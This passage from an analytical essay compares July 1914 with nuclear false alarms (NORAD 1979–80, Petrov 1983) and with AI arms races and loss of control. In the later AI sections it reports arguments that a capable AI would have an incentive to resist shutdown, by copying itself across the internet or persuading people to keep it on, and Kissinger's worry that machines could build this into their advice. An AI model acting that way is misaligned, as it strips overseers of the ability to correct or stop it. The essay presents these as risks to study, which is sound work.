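He also worried about how a nuclear war would end. To stop the Soviets from paralyzing American forces by killing the president, the military had arranged for authority over nuclear weapons to pass to the highest surviving commander. If the headquarters of the bomber force fell silent too, individual pilots could attack without further orders. Destroying the central command would therefore have the same effect as an order to launch. To end the war, the Soviets might then have to negotiate a cease-fire separately with five American commands.

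General William Odom is the clearest case of a book about 1914 changing nuclear policy. Odom, a military adviser on President Carter's National Security Council, had read Sidney Fay's *The Origins of the World War*. He told a Harvard seminar in 1980 that in a crisis "you tend to do the things you are organized to do", and that the way the United States was organized reminded him of 1914. By his account, the war plan of the early 1970s let a president either fire 70 to 80 percent of the country's nuclear megatonnage at once or do nothing. Odom wrote the final draft of Presidential Directive 59, which gave presidents a wider range of prepared options. A companion order, Directive 53, aimed to keep communications working during a nuclear war.

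Prepared options like those in Directive 59 would have helped the Kaiser on 1 August 1914, when Moltke told him that the army had only one plan. But such options are useless if the president can't send the order to use one. When the Carter administration rehearsed a Soviet attack on its command posts, the president lost contact with his forces. Bracken expected the improved system to fail early too, perhaps in the opening stages of an alert.

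In 1985 Allison, Albert Carnesale and Joseph Nye, all at Harvard, edited *Hawks, Doves, and Owls*, and that July they summarized it in *Of Hawks, Doves - and, Now, Owls* in The New York Times. Hawks feared that weakness would tempt the Soviet Union, as it had tempted Hitler at Munich. Doves feared that threats would provoke it, as the American oil embargo of 1941 helped to provoke Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. Owls thought nuclear war was most likely to start because events got out of control, and their example was the First World War.

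Oddly, Allison and his colleagues hardly mention control in their summary of the First World War. They say that most leaders in 1914 expected a short war and got four years of carnage. That would be a bad forecast, which leaders can make while fully in control. Their other examples show a loss of control more clearly. During the Cuban crisis, a different U-2 got lost and strayed over Soviet territory, and Kennedy learned that he could not supervise everything his armed forces were doing.

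The owls proposed practical measures: hot lines among all five countries with nuclear arsenals, regular talks with the Soviets on preventing crises, and electronic locks on the navy's nuclear weapons like those on land-based ones. They also wanted to train leaders much better for a nuclear crisis and to move short-range nuclear artillery back from the border between East and West Germany, where Washington would struggle to control it. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open centers for exchanging notices of missile tests. This was very much in the spirit of the owls' proposals, though others had also asked for such measures.

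Another reviewer in The New York Review of Books found much of this advice too obvious to help. On the morning of 28 October 1962, he had attended a meeting that senior British defense officials called because they believed nuclear war might begin that day. As they sat down, the radio reported that Khrushchev had given way. Lord Mountbatten, who chaired the chiefs of staff, asked what they would have done if he had not, and nobody had an answer.

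### Normal accidents and reliable organizations

Bracken's phrase "tight coupling" was also central to the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Parts fail in almost every system, and in most systems this causes little trouble. Perrow thought such failures lead to disaster when a system's parts both interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled.

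Perrow argued that two properties of a system together lead to accidents. The first is interactive complexity, which means that the parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't see or immediately understand. This often happens because one component does several jobs, so when it breaks, several things go wrong at once and seem unrelated. The second is tight coupling, which means that there is no slack or "give" between the parts. When a system has both, operators don't know what is happening and have no time to find out. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they come from the way the system is built, not because they are frequent.

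A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its failures rarely kill anyone. Perrow classed railways as the opposite, tightly coupled but fairly simple. If he is right, the railways of 1914 were unlikely to have a normal accident, because an official can work out which other trains a late one will delay. The interactions that surprised people in July 1914 were between governments.

Another group of scholars, several of them at Berkeley, studied organizations that do dangerous work with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They concluded that good design and management could make even very hazardous technology extremely safe. People call their view high reliability theory. Borrie (2014), in *A Limit to Safety*, reproduces a comparison of the two theories by Scott Sagan, whose work on the offensive plans of 1914 came up earlier. In simplified form it looks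 like this:

| | High reliability theory | Normal accidents theory |
|---|---|---|
| **Priorities** | Safety comes first. | Safety competes with other goals. |
| **Backups** | They make a reliable whole out of unreliable parts. | They add complexity and encourage people to take risks. |
| **Who decides** | People on the spot, so that they can respond to surprises. | Complexity calls for local decisions, but tight coupling calls for central ones. |
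| **Learning** | Organizations learn from accidents and simulations. | Blame, denial and faulty reports get in the way. |

Sagan tested the theories on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using formerly classified records. These forces were a favorable case for high reliability theory because they had plenty of money and strict discipline, everyone involved understood what an accident could do, and their public safety record looked excellent.

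Sagan found trouble of the kind Perrow expected. In January 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs caught fire and crashed near Thule, Greenland, where the United States had a radar station that watched for Soviet missiles. The bomber's crew was there to check whether the station still existed if headquarters lost contact with it. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. If there had been one, headquarters would have lost contact with both the station and the bomber at once, which would have looked like the start of a Soviet attack.

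There is also evidence that the Air Force put other goals ahead of safety. In the 1970s, Borrie reports, it resisted fitting extra safety devices to its warheads because it preferred to spend the money on new weapons. It kept old Titan missiles in service longer than was safe because they were useful bargaining chips in arms control talks. In 1980 a technician in Arkansas dropped a tool that pierced a Titan missile in its silo and caused a fuel leak. The missile later exploded, but its warhead did not.

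Nuclear forces also have a conflict of aims that an aircraft carrier's deck crew does not. The political scientist Bruce Blair, whom Borrie quotes, found that measures to make nuclear weapons quick to use in wartime competed with measures to prevent their unauthorized or mistaken use, especially in a crisis.

Still, Sagan did not find an accidental nuclear war, or even an accidental nuclear explosion. He had to rely on near misses, and people disagree about how near they were. Perrow's theory gives no date by which the accident has to happen, so its supporters can always say it hasn't happened yet.

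### What went wrong, and what stopped it

On 27 October 1962, the day the Soviets shot down the U-2, American warships near Cuba were dropping small depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to Nautilus, two of the three senior officers aboard thought they were under full attack and wanted to fire the torpedo at an American aircraft carrier. The third, Vasili Arkhipov, refused, and the submarine surfaced and went home. The story depends mostly on what crew members recalled some forty years later, and they disagree on how close the captain came to firing.

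Machines gave false warnings from early on. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack. The best-documented alarms came later, at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes them using declassified documents.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and at the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Missile crews went on high alert. Ten fighters took off, and so did the flying command post from which the president was supposed to direct a nuclear war, without the president on board. Operators then checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. This took six minutes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Another of its accounts,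 *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, adds that relations with Moscow were fairly calm, so some officers were skeptical from the start.

Software that simulated an attack had been running as a test and got into the live warning display in a way that NORAD could never reproduce. The Pentagon wrongly told reporters that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake. The failure was much like those Perrow described, since a test meant to make the system more reliable produced the false alarm.

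On 3 June 1980 a NORAD computer that routinely reported how many missiles the Soviets had launched began putting 2s in place of 0s, so its reports went from 000 missiles to 002 and then 200. Bomber crews ran to their planes and started the engines. Once again the satellites and radars showed nothing. NORAD kept its computers running to find the fault, and on 6 June the same error put bomber crews on alert again. Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip, but Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that they could not get it to fail in tests.

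During one of these alarms, Odom telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning. He said the Soviets had launched 250 missiles, then called back to say it was 2,200. A president would have had three to seven minutes to decide whether to retaliate. Brzezinski was about to call Carter when Odom rang a third time to say that the other warning systems showed no attack. Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980.

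The Soviets had a similar alarm just after midnight on 26 September 1983. A new satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether this was an attack. He doubted the Americans would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he did not much trust the new system, and the ground radars showed nothing. He reported a malfunction. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket flames.

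These cases give some support to both theories of accidents. NORAD learned from 1979. It stopped people from running training tapes on the main system, and it launched no fighters in June 1980. Separate sensors contradicted each of NORAD's false alarms, as backups are meant to do. But the tests caused one alarm and the search for a fault caused another, and officials had given the public a misleading explanation of the first. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that people were complacent about them.

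Brown told Carter to expect more false alerts from some unrelated fault, but was confident that "human safeguards", meaning the people who read the data, would prevent anything irreversible. Arkhipov and Petrov are the best examples of such safeguards, though their colleagues might not have done the same.

### Whether wars start by accident

Some historians think the subject is overblown because wars don't start by accident. The best known is the Australian Geoffrey Blainey. In *The Causes of War* (1973; fourth edition 2025), he looks at three centuries of wars and concludes that "No wars are unintended or 'accidental'" (quoted in Lehmann, *The Paradoxes of War*). Leaders often don't intend a war to be as long or as bloody as it becomes, and they don't intend to lose it. Blainey thinks most wars begin because leaders on both sides are too optimistic about winning.

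The British military historian Michael Howard held much the same view, and wrote that he had yet to find an accidental war. He also thought the leaders of 1914 would have handled the crisis very differently if people had not generally accepted war as a tolerable way to settle disputes.

Marc Trachtenberg, who later wrote an essay on what he called the "accidental war" question, reached a similar conclusion by studying 1914. Strategists who worried about inadvertent war usually cited the July Crisis as proof that it could happen. If ministers in 1914 knew roughly what mobilization would lead to and went ahead for political reasons, the theory loses its main example. It could still be true of nuclear weapons, but its supporters would have to show this with evidence about the weapons and how governments handle them.

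People still make the skeptics' argument. In their book on defending Taiwan, Pottinger and Turpin (2024) say that a collision between Chinese and American forces might be a pretext for war but would not cause one. *Wars Are Not Accidents*, a 2024 *Foreign Affairs* article, calls truly inadvertent wars rare and gives several recent examples of restraint. In January 2024 a drone strike by an Iranian-backed group killed three American soldiers, and in April Iran fired a large number of drones and missiles at Israel. Neither attack led to a full-scale war at the time.

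The skeptics are persuasive about collisions and border incidents. An incident can start a war only if somebody decides to respond with one, and governments that don't want a war usually find a way to avoid it. This is also the best reason to doubt that a torpedo from B-59 would automatically have led to a nuclear exchange. Kennedy would still have had to choose what to do next, though after a nuclear attack on his navy.

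Blainey's three centuries of wars are much weaker evidence about false alarms, because nearly all of those wars were fought before it was physically possible for a faulty instrument to set off a war within minutes. No instrument could have made the Kaiser believe that Berlin had twenty minutes left, and he had no weapon that could destroy Russia before someone checked the warning. Blainey could still call a nuclear war that began with a false alarm intended, since a president would have deliberately decided to launch the missiles, but that would not make false alarms any less dangerous.

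His theory about optimism is somewhat reassuring. The owls compared a nuclear weapon to a crystal ball, because any sane leader can see in advance how a nuclear war would end. A.J.P. Taylor, who blamed the timetables for 1914, believed almost until his death that some crisis would sooner or later cause a third world war. Van Creveld, in *Slithering into War*, replies that before 1914 even a country that lost a war did not risk the death of most of its people. But this reassurance doesn't extend to leaders who think an attack has already begun, because they no longer believe they can choose peace.

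### How close the near misses were

Chatham House, the London research institute, published a list of thirteen nuclear incidents in 2014 and concluded that the world had been lucky. Its researchers found that individuals had "saved the day" on several occasions, often by disobeying instructions. Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist who worked on the study, warns in *The unbearable lightness of luck* that people who forget the role of luck become too confident that they can control a nuclear crisis.

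Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink"—really?*, examined 37 supposed nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He rates them from "not-so-close" to "very distant" and credits the people involved, who with rare exceptions behaved prudently. In *How Dangerous?* (2020), Francis Gavin also notes that governments have gone through innumerable crises since 1945 without using a nuclear weapon.

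The two sides agree about most of the facts but differ over whether a careful officer counts as part of the system or as luck. Petrov's superiors had put him there to use his judgment, so Tertrais can reasonably say that the system worked. But they had not chosen him for his willingness to distrust their satellites, so the other side can reasonably call that luck.

The long peace doesn't settle the matter either. Hellman notes that if deterrence failed with a probability of 1 percent a year, a child born today would more likely than not experience a nuclear war. At that rate, the chance of avoiding one for the 77 years from the first Soviet bomb test in 1949 to 2026 is 0.99⁷⁷, or about 46 percent, so it isn't surprising that we did. At 5 percent a year, the chance is only about 2 percent. The record is therefore good evidence against an annual risk as high as 5 percent, but it can't distinguish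 a risk of 1 percent from one a thousand times smaller.

Near misses add some information because they show which safeguards failed and which held. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a serious false alarm reaches commanders once a year. In calm times, other sensors fail to contradict it one time in 100, and leaders who still believe it launch one time in 20. The chance of war is then 1 in 2,000 per alarm, and so per year. Now suppose the same computers produce the alarm during a crisis. Real missile tests and alerts make the other sensors' readings harder to interpret, so they fail to contradict the alarm one time in 10, and leaders who already expect an attack launch one time in 4. The chance of war from that alarm is 1 in 40, fifty times higher.

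Sagan criticizes the official confidence after 1980 because American officers might have been much jumpier if the Soviets had happened to be testing missiles at that moment, or if relations had been worse. The alarm of September 1983 is some evidence against this. It came less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, when relations were very bad, and Petrov still doubted his screen. That is only one case, though, and Bennett points out that the list of known cases is incomplete because governments keep many records secret.

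Bracken's interlocking alerts resemble July 1914 more closely than these false alarms do, because the information about other countries' armies in 1914 was exaggerated but mostly real. However, there is little evidence for interlocking alerts. In the Cuban crisis of 1962, unlike in 1914, one side raised its alert and the other mostly did not. The Soviet Union apparently avoided any drastic alert, and Schelling thought it may have done so on purpose to keep things calm. A chapter in *Hawks, Doves, and Owls* reported that in the 1980s no Soviet bombers stood on day-to-day alert and only a small fraction of the missile submarines were available to retaliate against a surprise attack.

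The American alerts of 1979 and 1980 don't seem to have set off Soviet ones either. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, sent Carter a worried message five days after the November alarm, by which time the story was in the newspapers. The National Security Archive can't tell whether Soviet intelligence noticed the alert when it happened. In June 1980 reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet duty officers might see an American alert on their screens and respond, and whether that could start a chain reaction. An official would not rule it out and said he hoped the Soviets had "the safeguards we do".

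## The case that 1914 warns of technology escaping human direction

In May 2023 Henry Kissinger, a former US secretary of state, told The Economist that the United States and China were in "the classic pre-World War I situation" (reported in Fortune by Bove, 2023). He thought neither country had much room for political concessions, so any disturbance could end in catastrophe. He also feared that machines might soon be able to refuse to be shut off.

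The fear of a crisis between two governments that can't give way is separate from the fear of a machine that nobody can shut off, because either would be dangerous without the other. Kissinger didn't explain how one leads to the other. He named artificial intelligence, along with nuclear weapons, as a reason why this was "not a normal circumstance", which makes it a difference from 1914 rather than a similarity. *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023) raised both fears together again that October, asking whether superhuman machines would threaten humanity's position and whether AI could erode nuclear deterrence.

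Other writers worry more about the competition to build and use AI. So people who apply the lesson of 1914 to advanced technology may mean that leaders will lose control of a crisis, rivals will lose control of a competition, or people will lose control of a machine. Each claim needs different evidence about 1914.

### A crisis that moves faster than its leaders

Kissinger's remark about concessions describes July 1914 well, since leaders in both Vienna and St. Petersburg thought that backing down would ruin them. But leaders who have time can sometimes find a way to concede. In October 1962, Kennedy did not want to be seen trading American missiles in Turkey for Soviet missiles in Cuba, so on the twelfth day of the crisis he secretly promised to remove the American ones.

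In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) warn of a "flash war", in which automated forces attack and counterattack too quickly for people to step in. They compare it to the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to each other and a trillion dollars of stock value vanished in minutes.

In one fictional scenario, officers first ask AI systems to analyze intelligence and suggest plans, and find that the systems do this better than people. Then a new weapon makes surprise attacks faster and harder to detect. Commanders who fear that they could not respond in time reluctantly let the systems retaliate on their own. One day a system malfunctions, reports an attack that isn't happening and strikes back, and the other side's system responds. The war ends before anyone works out how it started.

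Automatic retaliation was not a new idea. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a 2014 leak revealed that the National Security Agency, which conducts electronic spying for the United States, was developing MonsterMind, a program to detect and block cyberattacks automatically. Some people suggested that it might later counterattack without a human decision.

The crisis of July 1914 took five weeks, far longer than a flash war would, and both the tsar and the Kaiser called a halt along the way. This supports the argument about automated forces more than it weakens it, because both rulers used delays that generals would automate their forces to remove. The tsar's telegrams had not yet gone out when he called his halt, and the Kaiser could still send men by car to fetch his soldiers back from Luxembourg.

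An example with invented numbers illustrates how much the delays could matter. Suppose five steps separate a false alarm from a war, and at each step the people in charge have an even chance of noticing the mistake and stopping. War then follows about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵). If automated systems have only a one-in-twenty chance of stopping at each step, war follows about 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵). The real difference would probably be smaller, since people who miss a mistake at one step are more likely to miss it at the next.

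The Flash Crash also suggests a remedy. The main futures contract stopped falling after the exchange's computers paused trading in it for five seconds. An exchange can do this because every trader has to go through it. Two armies have no such intermediary, so their governments would have to agree on pauses in advance and trust each other to keep to them.

Governments may also decide not to automate this much. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, mention that several countries have given assurances about keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons, but doubt that every nuclear power would do so. The Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system that partly automated the decision to launch, and a weak country that was losing ground might want one too.

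Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, consider a different kind of crisis, in which one country is close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They propose that rivals deter each other by threatening to sabotage any such project with cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on data centers.

A government that expected a rival's AI to pull far ahead could reason as the German generals did about Russia, perhaps with months left to act instead of years. This would resemble 1914 more closely than a flash war does. The threat of sabotage might persuade both sides to go slowly, but it also gives each a reason to attack before it is too late.

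Rendall and colleagues think a preventive war of this sort is possible but doubtful. Policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either one risking nuclear war to stop research that looks harmless. They might risk it, though, if a rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves at great speed. Two governments could also each believe that they were ahead and would win, because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, or than the Russian soldiers and railway lines that the German General Staff could count.

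### Rivals who automate because others might

Some soldiers take the opposite lesson from 1914. Lieutenant General Michael Groen, then head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, brought up 1914 when a moderator asked what worried him, according to Breaking Defense's *JAIC Chief Asks*. He thought AI would help commanders make sound decisions so much faster that an army without it would be like cavalry charging machine guns.

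Groen has a point. Governments in July 1914 acted on exaggerated reports of each other's preparations, and a system that corrected those reports quickly would have been very useful. But if every army follows his advice, they all decide faster and none gains time. The commanders in the 2023 scenario are in this position. They would prefer that all countries automate less, but they don't trust their adversaries to hold back.

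The political scientist Allan Dafoe gave the idea a general form in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Many scholars of technology reject the view that technology follows its own course and society has to adapt, because when they study an invention closely, they find people choosing between designs. Dafoe thinks both sides can be right at different scales. People do make these choices, but over decades and across many countries, military and economic competition puts those who make certain choices at a disadvantage. A country that turns down an effective weapon may lose a war, or may see the danger in time and copy its rivals. Either way the weapon spreads, even if most people would have preferred to live without it.

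European armies before 1914 fit this account quite well. Prussia beat France in 1870 with conscripts, trained reservists and a general staff that planned its railway movements, and the other continental powers copied these methods. In 1913 Germany enlarged its army and France lengthened military service from two years to three. Russia was planning an expansion that alarmed the German generals.

It is less clear that everyone would have preferred to stop. Tsar Nicholas proposed a halt to the growth of armaments in 1898, partly because Russia could hardly afford to match Austria-Hungary's new quick-firing guns. The powers met at The Hague the next year but did not agree to limit the size of their armies. France wanted its Russian ally to mobilize faster, and many officers believed in rapid attack for its own sake. Governments wanted their enemies to mobilize more slowly, but there is much less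 evidence that they would have slowed their own mobilization in exchange.

Hendrycks and colleagues give a numerical example of why a government might accept a terrible risk. Military leaders might think that making weapons more autonomous carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of superhuman AI, while holding back carries a 99 percent chance of losing a war. If C is the harm from losing control and L is the harm from losing the war, the expected harm is 0.1C for automating, assuming it prevents defeat, and 0.99L for holding back. Automating then looks better whenever C is less than 9.9 times L, so a leader who thought human extinction was nine times as bad as defeat would go ahead.

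But the 99 percent depends on what the enemy does. If both countries hold back, neither faces that disadvantage or runs the 10 percent risk. If both automate and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses control is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent, and neither gains an advantage.

In their 2025 strategy, Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and expect that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. They also describe a slower loss of control, in which competitors feel forced to automate and gradually hand over more authority.

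Racing can also make the technology itself more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues point out that advanced AI is quicker to build without worrying about safety, so the least careful competitor may finish first. A country in a hurry spends less time and money on safety research. It also keeps more secrets, which makes it harder to work with other countries or debate the risks publicly. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Several of these groups dismissed safety concerns.

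Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the risk of losing control of AI was a reason to race harder, because a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to make its AI safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed the United States would want to use its lead this way and that China would not start a preventive war in the meantime. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares much about whether a superintelligence would be safe. The history of 1914 also gives reason for doubt, because Germany could mobilize much faster than Russia and its generals treated this lead as something to use before it disappeared.

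Much depends on whether the other side is racing at all, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China doesn't talk or act in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, as saying that people associated with the United States constructed almost all of the story of a race. The United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

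If they are right, the situation is like the first mobilization game, in which both countries like peace best and hold back as long as each expects the other to. Talk of a race could then start one, much as French and Russian officials overestimated Germany's precautions in July 1914 and stepped up their own. But if either country would race even against a rival that held back, reassurance won't help. China's public behavior is only moderate evidence on this point, because a country racing in secret would also try to look calm, as Russia did in 1914.

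Still, even hostile countries do not want each other to lose control of a superintelligence, a shared interest that Germany and Russia did not have in 1914. Both sides could therefore gain from giving away methods for making AI safe. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States shared information about electronic locks for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union for much the same reason.

### Did the plans command the generals?

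Some people take the comparison with 1914 further and liken mobilization to a computer program that the generals wrote but could not stop once it was running. In the same way, an AI system might end up commanding the people who made it.

1914 would be a precedent for technology escaping human direction only if a technical system had acted against the instructions of the people responsible for it. None of the well-known episodes fits that description. The trains went where officials sent them. Ham compares sending the first train to pushing the nuclear button, but he also says that the trains were difficult rather than technically impossible to stop. He means that their departure would set off the enemy's trains, so the obstacle was a rival army. The timetables could not prevent anyone from ordering a halt, although Sazonov tried to prevent such an order by telling the chief of staff to smash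 his telephone.

People who worry about advanced AI fear that the machine itself might do something like this, for reasons Rendall and colleagues explain. Developers often train an AI system by rewarding what it does, but many different goals could lead it to do the same things in training, so they can't be sure which goal it has learned. A system is more likely to achieve almost any goal if nobody switches it off. Even without being conscious or hating anyone, a very capable system would therefore have a reason to stop people from switching it off, perhaps by copying itself across the internet or persuading them to leave it on.

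Rendall and colleagues say that the danger of losing control of AI is new. They call the other two dangers they see in an AI race, being overtaken by a rival and setting off a war, "familiar from past arms races". If they are right, the arms race before 1914 can't be a precedent for losing control of a machine, however historians interpret the July Crisis. That doesn't make the danger less likely, but the evidence for it has to come from somewhere else, such as experiments with AI systems.

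The July Crisis is relevant to a less dramatic possibility, that people lose control through the advice they get. Kissinger told The Economist that once machines recognized that they could refuse to be shut off, they could "build it into their advice" beforehand. The Kaiser depended on advice in a similar way, because he could not check Moltke's claim that it was too late to turn the army east. So did Russia's leaders when their generals objected to a partial mobilization. In both countries, experts had narrowed their rulers' choices before the last days of the crisis.

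A government that let an AI system draw up its war plans could find itself in the Kaiser's position. But the Kaiser could at least dismiss his adviser, and he replaced Moltke with Falkenhayn in September 1914.

Schelling's householder and burglar may also offer a parallel. People might fear that an AI system was about to gain the upper hand, while the system predicted that they would try to shut it down. Rendall and colleagues think both might then have an incentive to strike first, as two nervous armies would, even if both would rather cooperate. This reasoning assumes a machine that has its own aims and can anticipate what people will do, and 1914 is no evidence that anyone will build one.

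### Handing over the control loop

People can also lose control without a machine rebelling. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set goals that one could plausibly achieve and then reliably achieve them. This requires what they call a control loop, in which somebody or something repeatedly senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes. A thermostat has a simple control loop. It measures the temperature of a room and turns the heating on or off.

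Besides a working loop, whoever is in control needs the ability to change goals when circumstances change and enough different responses for the problems they are likely to meet. A small heater can't keep a room warm in a blizzard, however good its thermostat is. The parts of an organization must also not work against each other.

By these standards, Germany was in poor control of its own affairs on 1 August 1914. The government received false information because Lichnowsky misunderstood Grey. It also had too few options, since the army had only one deployment plan. The generals had hidden the planned attack on Liège from the chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, until 31 July, so for most of the crisis he was negotiating against a deadline he did not know about. An essay from the Carnegie Corporation of New York compares the leaders of 1914, whom technology had outpaced, with leaders who struggle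 to understand AI today. Bethmann Hollweg's problem was simpler, because his own generals could have told him what he needed to know.

People carried out every part of the German loop, though, and could have repaired much of it with better briefings and a second plan. Chin and colleagues think earlier tools of war changed what armies could do, whereas AI can also take over deciding what they will do. Some autonomous weapons can already perform the whole loop by finding a target, choosing what to do about it and attacking. People can therefore give up control one function at a time, to systems far less capable than a superintelligence.

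Keeping a person formally in charge may not prevent a loss of control. Chin and colleagues note that people often defer to a machine's flawed recommendations, especially when they are short of time or unsure whether they have the authority to intervene.

They also give an example in which a modest technical failure leads to a military crisis. An AI system that watches a border makes too many errors, so the government sends combat-ready troops to guard the border while the system is repaired. The neighboring country takes this as preparation for an attack. The system only malfunctions, and people make all the dangerous decisions afterwards, as they did in 1914.

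Chin and colleagues advise organizations to give AI systems more responsibility in small, reversible steps. This is sensible for a company, but an army that reverses a step may fall behind its enemy. Chin and colleagues think the fear that "the other side might be doing it" could lead governments to give AI systems far too much responsibility, although they suspect that talk of an AI race may be mostly rhetoric.

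This is where the three kinds of lost control connect, and I think it is where the comparison with 1914 is most useful.

Rivals who are afraid of being slower hand over sensing to machines, then decisions, then retaliation. People take each step deliberately, and each may be reasonable given what the other rivals are doing. But in the next crisis, no leader has the hours that the tsar had in July 1914 to change his mind about mobilization.

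This argument rests on governments having given up their own time to decide because they feared their rivals, not on a runaway machine in 1914. Moltke's plan for Liège is a good example, because it took away days in which the chancellor could have negotiated. Gavin and others doubt that railways and modern technology are similar enough for the lesson to carry over, but fear of rivals is at least an easy motive to recognize.

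The historical record supports the three claims to very different degrees:

| Claim about advanced technology | What 1914 would have to show | How well the record shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders will lose control of a crisis because they have too little time. | Leaders tried to stop a general war, but military plans left them too little time. | Partly. The German plan cut negotiations short, but most leaders knew the risks, and some withdrew orders. |
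| Rivals will lose control of a competition because each fears falling behind. | Governments built faster and larger armies because others did, and all would have preferred that nobody had. | Well for the copying, poorly for the preference. The tsar proposed a halt in 1898, but many officers wanted speed for its own sake. |
| People will lose control of a machine. | A technical system acted against the orders of the people responsible for it. | Not at all. The nearest case is a ruler who depended on experts he could not check. |

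## The case against the comparison, and how much one war can prove

Gavin thinks it is a mistake to blame technology for the war in 1914. "Railways did not cause World War I," he writes, because the great powers already had reasons to fight. German ambitions at sea and on the continent alarmed other powers, France wanted Alsace and Lorraine back, Austria-Hungary feared Serbian nationalism, and Russia hoped to gain as the Ottoman Empire shrank. He criticizes international relations scholars for choosing one military technology, deciding whether it helps attackers or defenders, and using it to explain why wars become more or less likely. He advises governments today to understand their rivals' aims before worrying about their military technology.

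### Railways and cyber weapons compared

Gavin still finds four likenesses between railways and cyber capabilities. Both are mainly useful in war for helping other forces. A train delivers soldiers, and a cyber attack may blind an enemy's radar, but neither can occupy a country. Both grew up as civilian technologies that made people much richer, so restricting them is expensive, and their military uses can be hard to tell from peaceful ones. Both also drew countries closer together, which did not prevent war in 1914. Both speed up a war once it begins.

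The differences are larger:

| | Railways before 1914 | Cyber capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Can rivals see them?** | Yes. Countries build track in the open over many years. | Mostly not. What matters is software and the people who write it. |
| **Can rivals measure them?** | Fairly well, by counting lines and trains. | Hardly at all until somebody uses them. |
| **Is it clear who is attacking?** | Yes. | Often not, and some attackers may stay anonymous for good. |
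| **Who has them?** | Mainly states. | States and many other groups. |
| **Can users change course?** | With difficulty, once the trains are running. | Easily. They can make an attack larger or smaller as they go. |

These differences make 1914 a poor guide to cyber conflict, but they don't make it safe. A general who can't see his enemy's preparations has nothing to react to, which might prevent the kind of spiral that began on 25 July, but he may also assume the worst. Gavin worries that attacks on communications could leave one or both sides unable to tell what is happening, giving each a reason to strike first.

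AI data centers are large, expensive and hard to hide, like railways, but a trained model is a file that somebody can copy, like a cyber weapon.

Gavin's claim that political rivalry caused the war does not fully explain its timing. Levy and Vasquez see this problem in such explanations, because the same rivalries had lasted through several earlier crises. Rivalry explains why governments were willing to fight each other at some point, but it does much less to explain why Germany's only real attempt to restrain its ally in July 1914 lasted about ten hours. Gavin partly allows for this when he grants that faith in railways and other new military tools encouraged governments to gamble on a short war.

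More importantly, he also concedes that Europe had strikingly few institutions for handling a crisis. Armies could move much faster than before, but governments had not become any better at sharing and weighing information. He imagines a 1914 with counterparts to the United Nations, where rivals could talk, NATO, where allies could coordinate their plans, and the American National Security Council, where generals and ministers could consult each other. He thinks these might have kept the crisis from growing into a great power war, even if they left the rivalries in place. He sees a similar lag today in cyber policy, which most countries divide among several agencies.

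This argument is convincing about what went on inside governments. A council of ministers and generals would probably have told Bethmann Hollweg about the attack on Liège long before 31 July. The argument is less convincing about relations between rivals, because Europe already had a way for them to talk. The ambassadors of the great powers had met in London during the Balkan Wars, with Grey in the chair. Austria-Hungary and Germany refused another such conference in July 1914, and they could also have ignored a United Nations.

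### Machines that need people

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, the political scientist Jon Lindsay (2023) doubts that armies can hand a war over to machines. He describes AI systems as making predictions by filling in missing information from data. People still have to supply the data and judge what is worth doing. A weather program can give the chance of rain, but you have to decide whether you would rather get wet or carry an umbrella. As predictions become easier to make, good data and good judgment become more valuable, because predictions are of little use without them.

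Businesses often have stable rules, plenty of records and fairly clear goals. Wars, by contrast, are rare and no two are the same, the enemy tries to be unpredictable, and people on the same side disagree about what they are fighting for. Lindsay therefore expects armies that use more AI to need more people to collect data, repair systems and argue about aims.

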